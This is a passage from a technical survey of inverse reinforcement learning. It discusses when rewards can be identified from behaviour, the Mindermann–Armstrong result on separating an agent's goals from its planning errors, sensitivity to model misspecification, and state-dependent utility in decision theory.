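Let $U_1$ be the set of all such functions, and define $U_2$ and $U_3$ in the same way for two other environments. An observer who has seen the policies in environments 1 and 2 is left with differences that belong to both $U_1$ and $U_2$. Two rewards produce the same policy in environment 3 exactly when their difference belongs to $U_3$. The observer can therefore safely use any fitting reward in environment 3 if and only if

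$$U_1 \cap U_2 \subseteq U_3.$$

Identifying the reward up to a constant is a much stronger requirement, since the overlap between $U_1$ and $U_2$ must then contain only constants. In Rolland and colleagues' model of an investing firm, the overlap had 248 dimensions instead of one, but none of the remaining differences affected how the firm would invest in the new environment.

With only one observed environment, the condition becomes $U_1 \subseteq U_3$, so every shaping that is harmless in the old environment must also be harmless in the new one. Even a small change in the environment usually violates this condition, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorems.

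Estimation errors weaken the guarantee. According to Rawat and Rust, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that meeting the rank condition is not enough when data are finite. The error in the reward then also depends on how much the observed environments differ, measured by the angles between their transition laws.

### Choosing when the candidates disagree

Sometimes the remaining rewards lead to different decisions and the observer can't collect more evidence. Suppose the café has closed, and a friend who has only seen the commuter's optimal route must decide whether the commuter should ride straight to the office or stay at home. For simplicity, suppose the friend knows that staying at home is worth 0 to the commuter and the café route was worth 5.5. The friend can then infer from the commuter's behaviour only that the direct ride is worth at most 5.5. Let $L$ be the lowest value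 of the direct ride that the friend considers possible.

If the friend treats all values between $L$ and 5.5 as equally likely, the direct ride is worth $(L + 5.5)/2$ on average, so she should ride if $L$ is above −5.5. If she instead wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible, she should stay at home whenever $L$ is negative. A third rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the better choice. Riding could leave her $-L$ worse off than staying at home, and staying could leave her 5.5 worse off than riding, so under this rule she should also ride if $L$ is above −5.5.

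With $L$ = −2, the friend should send her to the office under the average and regret rules, but keep her at home under the worst-case rule. With $L$ = −50, the friend should keep her at home under all three rules, although the ride is really worth 5 to her. The decision depends on $L$, which her past behaviour can't reveal because she never took the direct ride.

Lazzati and Metelli's average of the candidates has the same limitation, because it depends on which rewards the observer includes and how much weight each one gets. The rule should also suit the purpose, since someone controlling a dangerous machine has more reason to guard against the worst case than someone recommending a cycle route.

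### Rewards for predicting an opponent

In a game, the other players are part of each agent's environment, so the environment changes whenever one of them adopts a new policy. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study what an observer has to learn when it is one of the players. In their model, a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds to it. The leader knows its own reward but has to infer the follower's. They require only that the inferred reward lead the leader to a good policy, even if it isn't the follower's true reward.

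For example, suppose rangers patrol either the north or the south of a park each day, and a poacher decides where to hunt. The south is worth 1 to the poacher whether or not the rangers are there. One kind of poacher gets 4 from the north when it is unpatrolled and 0 when it is patrolled. Another kind gets 2 from the north every day, because patrols never catch him. If the rangers divide their days equally between the two areas, the north is worth 2 on average to both kinds of poacher. At a temperature of 1, both go north on 73 percent of days.

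The rangers could watch for years without learning which kind of poacher they face. But patrolling the north every day would deter only the first kind, who would go there on 27 percent of days, while the second would still go on 73 percent.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can be unavoidable. In some games, no matter which single policy the leader keeps to, even unlimited observations of the follower's responses don't guarantee that the leader will find a nearly optimal policy. For any learning method, the loss in the worst case exceeds a fixed threshold at least half the time.

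The leader can learn more about the follower's reward by varying its own policy. It begins with a planned set of policies, then repeatedly chooses the policy for which the follower's response should be most informative, given its current estimate of the reward. If the follower is soft-optimal and its reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the leader's expected loss after $K$ such choices is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many observations.

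The number of observations this guarantee requires in the initial phase grows exponentially with the strength of the follower's preferences relative to its noise, because a follower with strong preferences almost never takes the actions it likes less. The theory covers repeated one-step games, and extending it to games in which actions change a lasting state is an open problem.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method in a simulated anti-poaching task, with 50 runs for each comparison. It roughly matched or improved on all the alternatives, including methods that received observations from an equilibrium of the game, which real rangers would not have. But the simulated poachers were soft-optimal, as the method assumes. The test therefore shows that choosing patrols well can speed up learning when the model is right, but it does not show how real poachers would respond.

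### Predicting behaviour that the model has not seen

The most direct way to check an inferred reward is to compare its predictions with new behaviour. How much the check reveals depends on how the new data differ from the data used to estimate the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on routes and daily activities, sets a strict standard. Trips left out of the estimation show how well a model predicts for the same population, network and kinds of actions. Data from a different setting test whether the model transfers. Judging whether the reward itself is right requires either a real intervention or simulated data generated from a known reward.

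Ziebart and colleagues (2008) tested their model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on trips left out of the estimation. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of these paths. This is good evidence that the model captures how the drivers choose routes under ordinary conditions. But every reward in the same class as the estimated one produces the same policy, so any of them would have predicted the routes equally well.

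#### Field experiments

Experiments with a control group offer a harder test. Researchers estimate preferences from people who did not receive a treatment, predict how the treatment would change behaviour, and compare the prediction with what happened in the treated group. Todd and Wolpin did this in 2006 for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. Rawat and Rust report that Todd and Wolpin's model accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour changed.

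This success supports the model's account of how families respond to money, which a purely statistical summary of untreated families' choices might have missed. But if a payment just adds a known amount to the reward for attending school, every reward in the class predicts the same response. So the experiment may not show whether a family sends a child to school because the child enjoys it now or because it will lead to better wages later. To separate these motives, researchers would need a change that affects them differently, such as a fall in the wages of educated workers.

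Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) ran a more recent test of this kind with people who read fiction in episodes. A reader weighs the cost of the next episode against the enjoyment of that episode and later ones. To separate present from future enjoyment, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up the story to zero and assumed that a reader gains nothing after leaving. They then used neural networks to estimate the reward for reading from the text of the chapters. Rawat and Rust report that this model, too, accurately predicted a treated group's behaviour from data on a control group.

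Lee and colleagues then used the model to compare ways of charging for episodes. They concluded that publishers could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, because free access helps readers get through them. The assumption that giving up has zero reward is fairly plausible here, since a reader who leaves stops dealing with the story. It would be less plausible if readers usually left for a rival story, whose value could depend on when they left.

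#### Transfer to a changed body

Fu, Luo and Levine's 2018 experiment with the four-legged robot changed the transition probabilities themselves, which makes it a test of transfer. The imitation method that failed when they disabled two legs trains one program, a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Its best possible score for a state and action is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

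where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the discounted numbers of times that the expert and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers depend on how the body moves, so the score is tied to a robot with four working legs. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the score is one half everywhere that either of them goes, and it no longer favours one action over another.

The method that succeeded divides the score for each move into two parts:

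$$g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The second part, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, is a potential shaping term. It is meant to absorb the value of reaching a better position, which depends on the body, and leave the immediate reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues then discarded $h$ and trained the damaged robot on $g$. Their guarantee needs a state-only reward partly because changes in $h$ could otherwise offset changes in $g$, and the division between the two parts would not be unique.

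The robot had to move in a new way, so its success is evidence against rewards that fit the original gait but would mislead a damaged robot. It helps much less in identifying a single reward, because any function that sufficiently favoured moving forward could have produced a crawl.

Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later tested an inferred reward in driving and reported that it guided a vehicle well in situations that had not occurred during training. Rawat and Rust warn that an inferred reward may still fail after a larger change in conditions. If a vehicle's reward mixes preferences with the traffic patterns of a city, the vehicle may drive well there but badly in the countryside.

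Tran and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, found limited evidence from travel research on actual interventions and on transfer between networks. They also note that an accurate reward may not be enough to predict the effect of a toll or a road closure. If thousands of drivers switch to the same road, it becomes slower, and some of them will switch again. Forecasting the result therefore requires a model of congestion as well as the drivers' preferences.

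## Can behaviour separate an agent's goals from its planning errors?

Each inference so far assumed a rule, such as optimal or soft-optimal choice, that turns the agent's reward into behaviour. People often follow neither rule. They put off work they want done and misjudge how long it will take, and they repeat these mistakes, so the errors don't average out as noise does. An observer who doesn't know which mistakes an agent makes has to infer both the reward function and the *planner*, which is the mapping from a reward function to a policy, including all the agent's errors and biases.

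In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) asked whether an observer can infer both an agent's goals and its planning errors from behaviour alone. They were motivated by the hope that machines could acquire human goals by watching people. They proved that behaviour is not enough, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

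### One choice and six explanations

Every night at eleven, a man can watch another episode of a series or go to bed, and he always watches. Suppose the episode is worth 0.4 to him, getting up tired is worth −0.6, and going to bed and getting up rested are each worth 0. Ignoring discounting, watching leaves him 0.2 worse off. But at eleven he gives the next morning only half its proper weight, so watching seems worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and he watches.

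Mindermann and Armstrong call a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ *compatible* with a policy π if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that the planner produces that policy when given that reward. They consider policies without randomness and rewards between −1 and 1. Many pairs are compatible with the man's behaviour:

| Planner | Episode | Bed | Getting up tired | Getting up rested | Better choice for him |
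|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the morning half weight | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | Bed |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Episode |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Episode |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Bed |
| Half weight, reversed | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Episode |

If the man plans optimally, he minds tiredness less and makes no mistake. Someone who knew him might find either of the first two explanations plausible.

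Mindermann and Armstrong call the next three pairs degenerate. The *indifferent* planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. Getting up is the only action available in the morning, so it receives 1 whether the agent is tired or not. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with the negative of the greedy planner's reward.

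The last pair reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. The negative of a planner acts as if the reward had the opposite sign, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Giving it the negative reward therefore produces the original behaviour. On this account the man dislikes the series, enjoys being tired and tries to make himself worse off. He gives the morning too little weight, so he wrongly thinks the episode is the worse choice, watches it and accidentally ends up better off.

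A friend who wanted to help him would switch off the television under some of these explanations and leave it on under others.

### Why more observation does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is simply to choose the planner that returns this policy whatever the reward. They also show that if a planner can produce the policy, some reward makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce it.

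The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the man for more nights adds no information. Seeing the agent in new environments helped Amin and Singh's observer, but that observer knew the agent was optimal. If the planner can be any function, it can behave differently in each environment, so an indifferent planner can return whatever the agent does in each one.

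An observer could assume that the agent plans in the same way in every environment. This rules out some strange planners, but not those that minimise reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that an agent that maximises its reward in every environment behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

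Reasoning with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The probability of a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

which the observer can't calculate without a probability $P(p)$ for each planner. Each pair either produces the observed policy or doesn't, so the data eliminate the incompatible pairs and leave the relative probabilities of the others exactly as they were before.

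### How costly could a mistake be?

Suppose someone acts on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ be their regret, or loss compared with the best policy, if they follow policy π and the true reward is $R$. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017: for any policy π,

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

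However carefully the helper chooses, some reward function makes the choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

To see why, let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and let $R$ be a reward under which it occurs, so that the best policy earns $M$ more than the worst. Under $R$, the helper's regret is how much less its policy earns than the best one. Under $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, so the helper's regret is how much more its policy earns under $R$ than the worst one. The two regrets add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

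If the man's friend considers only the first and last rewards in the table, the wrong decision about the television results in a loss of 0.2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.1 whichever reward is true, and no other rule does better in the worst case. In their introduction, Mindermann and Armstrong call the potential regret near-maximal, but this bound guarantees only half the maximum. It also concerns the worst possible reward, so a friend with any good reason to think that the man dislikes being tired can do better on average.

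### Does simplicity favour the right explanation?

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This might seem to help separate goals from planning errors, since an explanation like "he undervalues tomorrow" is shorter than a list of everything the person does. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

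Their argument starts from the fact that a program for any compatible planner-reward pair becomes a program for the policy when an instruction to apply the planner to the reward is added. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they are "ignore the reward and return this policy", together with a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, they are "take the action with the highest immediate reward" and "give 1 to the action this policy takes and 0 to the rest".

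An observer can start this process from the simplest compatible pair, so each degenerate pair is only a few instructions longer than that one. Reversing a pair takes just two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

How long "a few instructions" are depends on the programming language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be as large as one likes. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the man's behaviour is the single symbol "0" and all others are enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into a degenerate pair or into its reverse never adds more than $c$ to its complexity. For such languages they prove two results:

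- each of the three degenerate pairs is within $c$ of the lowest complexity of any compatible pair;
- a pair and its reverse differ in complexity by at most $c$.

They argue that $c$ should be small in ordinary programming languages, where a short loop can find the highest reward. But they have no formal test for whether a language is reasonable, and finding one is an open problem in complexity theory.

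If $c$ is large, explanations whose complexities are within $c$ of each other can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit gap makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another. But the proof gives no reason to expect the gap to favour the true pair.

#### The step without a proof

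The conclusion that simplicity favours the *wrong* explanation also requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture. They consider a pair sensible, or "reasonable", if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, but they have no formal definition of those judgements.

One of their arguments relies on how detailed human biases are. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complete policy already includes what people would pay, so although this detail makes the sensible pair long, it may not make it longer than the degenerate ones.

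Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that picking a sensible pair of planner and reward function takes information that the policy doesn't contain, because people disagree about what is rational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. These findings are good evidence that extra information is needed, but they don't show how much. The amount could be small, since choosing among a thousand candidates takes only ten bits. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they consider suggestive but not proof.

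#### Other measures of simplicity

A measure that counts running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner looks up the reward of every action and each lookup runs the whole policy. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the indifferent planner avoids this extra running time, and that the greedy pair can too if its planner can read the program that computes the reward, find the policy inside it and run it once. They only sketch the proof.

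Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair whose planner is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. It also wouldn't distinguish a sensible pair from its reverse.

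### Assuming a known bias

An observer can avoid the theorem by restricting which planners the agent might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences and biases together from the behaviour of agents that might hold false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ days away is worth $1/(1 + kt)$ of its immediate value, where $k$ sets how steeply the agent discounts. The value therefore falls quickly over the first days of delay and more slowly over later ones.

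Shah and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, but thirty days later takes \$100 at once over \$110 the next day. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k$ = 0.2, the \$110 is initially worth 15.3 and the \$100 is worth 14.3, but thirty days later they are worth 91.7 and 100. A constant discount factor never reverses the order in this way. An observer who assumes that money has a stable value to this person can therefore infer the shape of their discounting from the two choices.

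Assuming hyperbolic discounting makes other behaviour informative too. Shah and colleagues distinguish *naive* agents, which don't foresee their own changes of preference, from *sophisticated* ones, which do. In a simulated maze, the naive agent passes close to a small reward, gives in to temptation and stays there. The sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route around the small reward to reach a larger one. If the man set a timer every afternoon to switch off the television at eleven, an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting would conclude that he wants to sleep, while one who assumed he was optimal would need another explanation for the timer.

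An agent with a known bias can reveal more about its reward function than a perfectly rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the two rewards are, so its choice doesn't show which is larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

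Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

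### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of choosing one in advance. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and they added one of two further assumptions to avoid the impossibility result. The first is that the observer already knows the agent's reward in some tasks. The observer learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the reward in others. The second is that the agent is close to optimal, in which case the observer doesn't need to know any rewards. The observer trains a planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour.

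They tested both methods on simulated agents in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards. Six agents made no random errors: one was optimal and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Six more had the same planners with noise added. The planner was a neural network designed to imitate the usual step-by-step calculation of values. To score a method, Shah and colleagues computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results:

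| How the observer obtained the planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned with no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation, nothing learned | 96 | 48 | 72 |

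Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was smaller than the loss from using an approximate network. They based this on the optimal agent, for which exact calculation scored 98 percent and learning from known rewards scored 87 percent. However, when the agents were noisy, exact calculation relied on a wrong assumption about them and did much worse than the learned planners.

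The version with neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem in practice. Shah and colleagues also used the learned planners and rewards to predict moves in mazes with the walls rearranged. For the optimal agent, the version without either aid predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, more than any other method, compared with 64 percent for the version with a near-optimal start. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless as a guide to the agent's goals. Good predictions, even in new mazes, are therefore not evidence that an observer has correctly separated the planner from the reward.

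Both assumptions are harder to justify for people than for simulated agents. Knowing what someone wants in one task requires an earlier judgement about their goals. People also use different shortcuts in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so a planner learned from chess may not apply to saving for retirement. Assuming near-optimality excludes the reversed explanations, but the observer can't learn from behaviour how close to optimal the agent is.

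### Evidence other than choices

Mindermann and Armstrong use a hand of poker to show what an observer might learn by looking inside the agent. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, based on his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explanations fit her call.

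If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half. The other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. These programs differ even though they produce the same action. But the observer has to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. For a human Alice, the observer would have to establish what patterns of activity in her brain represent, which is much harder.

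Asking Alice what she wants raises a similar difficulty, because speaking is also an action. If the policy includes what she says, an indifferent planner can produce her words as easily as her bets. Her answer is evidence about her goals only if the observer assumes that she knows them and usually tells the truth. This assumption is often sensible, and much weaker than assuming optimal play, but her words don't prove it. A racing pulse or a facial expression is harder to fake, but the observer still needs a reason to connect it with a particular goal.

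### Assumptions that behaviour cannot test

Mindermann and Armstrong think it may still be possible to infer goals, because people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they haven't learned from observing behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*, because they include beliefs about what counts as approximately rational. They recommend looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

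This is a reasonable response to the theorem, since all the other responses rely on such assumptions. Agreement between people shows that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct.

The choice matters most when someone else influences the agent. Suppose a company manipulates people with an advertisement and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. That conclusion treats customers as rational, with a reward that favours the product whenever they have seen the advertisement. Alternatively, the advertisement may have overridden their planning without changing their reward. Both explanations fit the sales figures, so the observer needs a normative assumption to conclude that the advertisement manipulated customers.

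### How much does a slightly wrong planner matter?

No observer will have a perfect model of a person's planning. Skalse and Abate report that a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues found detectable differences between people's behaviour and data simulated from the standard models. In practice, it therefore matters whether an observer with a nearly correct model of planning will infer a nearly correct reward.

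Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three standard models tolerate when the observer has unlimited data:

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
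| Soft-optimal | Some, with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can therefore be quite wrong about the form of the noise and still learn which move is best, provided the agent chooses that move most often. An agent that errs a fifth of the time whatever the stakes meets this condition. The man with the television does not, and systematic biases like his mislead the observer because the most frequent choice is not the best one.

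#### A wrong discount factor or wrong transitions

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that however small the error in either, an observer can't guarantee an inferred reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This distance, which Skalse and Abate also used in their work on changed environments, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 0.5, they note, two rewards are almost unrelated. In their 2022 work, which required the inferred reward to have exactly the right best policies, they had expected small errors to have small effects.

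In the two rooms, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.5 but the observer thinks it is 0.9. The agent still ends in B with probability 0.8. The observer's candidate rewards then pay 1.386 − 0.9$D$ more for a move that ends in B and $D$ more for a move that starts there, where $D$ can be any number. With the agent's real discount factor, these rewards make ending in B better by

$$1.386 - 0.9D + 0.5D = 1.386 - 0.4D.$$

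If the observer settles on $D$ = 10, the result is −2.6, and someone using this reward to help the agent would send it to room A, which the agent tends to avoid. If the observer's discount factor is 0.51, the advantage is 1.386 − 0.01$D$, so the same mistake happens only if $D$ is above 139.

A restriction on the reward can therefore limit the error in the inferred reward. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the room, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, finds a difference of 1.54 instead of 2.773, which is too small but has the right sign. Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions may remove some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward has to satisfy the restriction.

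They also proved that a small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In any model where the policy changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards can produce almost identical policies and yet be almost as far apart as possible. This can happen when the agent is nearly indifferent between A and B. An agent that goes to B on 50.1 percent of moves slightly prefers B, while one that goes there on 49.9 percent slightly prefers A, so their policies are nearly the same but their preferences are opposite. This is less of a problem for agents with strong preferences, whose choices are far from even.

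#### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied an observer who infers a reward's parameters, θ, by choosing the values that make the observed actions most likely. They showed that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the error in θ can be very large even if the agent's planner is arbitrarily close to the one the observer assumes. Their construction changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer records, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

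Their good news is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the true policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the agent visits. A more accurate model of the agent therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the error.

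The bound holds only if the data determine a unique reward. Its constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

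For an observer with the wrong discount factor, they show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking 0.5 for 0.51 gives a limit of about 0.16. Mistaking 0.89 for 0.9 gives about 3.6, which is no help, because an observer who gave both actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 0.69.

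Skalse and Abate object that a unique reward is rare in practice and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring errors by the squared distance between rewards, since two rewards can be very close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. However, their own theorems allow rewards that few observers would propose, such as the nearly cancelling rewards in the two rooms. The two sets of results are compatible. A small error in the planner does limited harm when the observer has good reason to describe the reward with a few parameters that behaviour can determine, but may do great harm otherwise.

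Hong and colleagues' experiments each had a single unknown parameter, which is the favourable case. In their mazes, the parameter was the value of a goal, and the simulated agents were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In a spacecraft-landing game, the parameter was the position of the landing pad. In every experiment, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred parameter.

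They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the estimated position of the pad became more accurate. Many players crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. This may have been more a false belief about how the spacecraft moves than a planning error.

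## Can behaviour separate an agent's goals from its beliefs?

An observer who wants to help the people who crashed in the spacecraft-landing game needs to know whether they had a false belief or an unusual goal, because only those with a false belief need information. Most of the results so far assumed the observer knows what the agent believes about its environment and how much it discounts the future. Without that knowledge, the observer can misjudge the reward even if the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs.

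### Probability multiplied by worth

Decision theorists met this difficulty in single-step choices. Suppose Ana can choose between two free-lunch vouchers, one valid only if it rains tomorrow and the other only if it stays dry. She gives rain a probability of 0.5. Lunch is worth 2 to her on a wet day and 3 on a dry one, when she can eat outside. The wet-day voucher is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the dry-day voucher 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so she takes the dry-day one.

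Ben gives rain a probability of only 0.25, but lunch is worth 4 to him on a wet day and 2 on a dry one. The wet-day voucher is therefore worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to him and the dry-day voucher 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, the same as to Ana. An observer can't tell the two apart by offering other prizes if everything is worth twice as much to Ben as to Ana on wet days and two-thirds as much on dry days.

In general, an agent with *state-dependent utility* values an option at

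$$\sum_s p(s)\, u(x_s, s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability it gives to a state of the world $s$, and $u(x_s, s)$ is what the outcome $x_s$ is worth to it in that state. An observer can replace $p(s)$ with any other positive probabilities $q(s)$ and multiply every worth in state $s$ by $p(s)/q(s)$. Each term of the sum stays the same, so choices between such options determine only the products.

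Watching how the agents respond to news doesn't help either. Suppose both accept that a forecast triples the odds of rain. Ana's probability rises to 0.75 and Ben's to 0.5. Ana now values the wet-day voucher at 1.5 and the dry-day voucher at 0.75, while Ben values them at 2 and 1. Both switch to the wet-day voucher, which each values at twice the dry-day voucher.

The difference matters to someone who knows that the true probability, before any forecast, was 0.5. Ana already believed this, but Ben would have wanted the wet-day voucher from the start if he had known it.

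### Savage's assumption and the objection to it

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability derives a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices by assuming that the worth of an outcome does not depend on the state. Under the two axioms that matter most here, an agent must rank outcomes the same way in every state, and its preference for betting on one event rather than another must not depend on the prize. Together with Savage's other axioms, they imply that only one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices when combined with a state-independent utility. In the example, lunch must then be worth 2.5 in any weather, and the products 1 and 1.5 give rain a probability of 0.4, which neither Ana nor Ben believes.

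Some choices would show that the axioms are false. Ana prefers to bet on dry weather when the prize is lunch, but she might prefer to bet on rain if the prize were an umbrella. But if rain reduces the value of every prize by the same factor, her choices satisfy the axioms and the calculated probability is still not her belief.

Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and other economists therefore objected that the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities depends on a convention. An agent's choices may be consistent with a state-independent utility even if its actual utility depends on the state. Robert Aumann made a similar point in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation might prefer betting \$100 on her survival to betting it on a coin toss, even if he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would then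 assign her survival a probability above one half.

The convention doesn't hurt predictions of how people will bet, since a probability of 0.4 predicts both Ana's and Ben's choices. But it doesn't reliably show whether either of them is misinformed.

Drèze addressed this problem by studying agents who can influence which state occurs. The amount the man would pay for a better surgeon is evidence of how much his wife's survival itself matters to him, which bets on the outcome can't show. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed also using the choices an agent would make if given the probabilities. If told to suppose that rain has a probability of 0.5, Ana would choose the dry-day voucher and Ben the wet-day one. These choices distinguish Ana from Ben, but only if people can accurately report what they would choose under beliefs they don't hold.

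### Beliefs and patience in sequential choice

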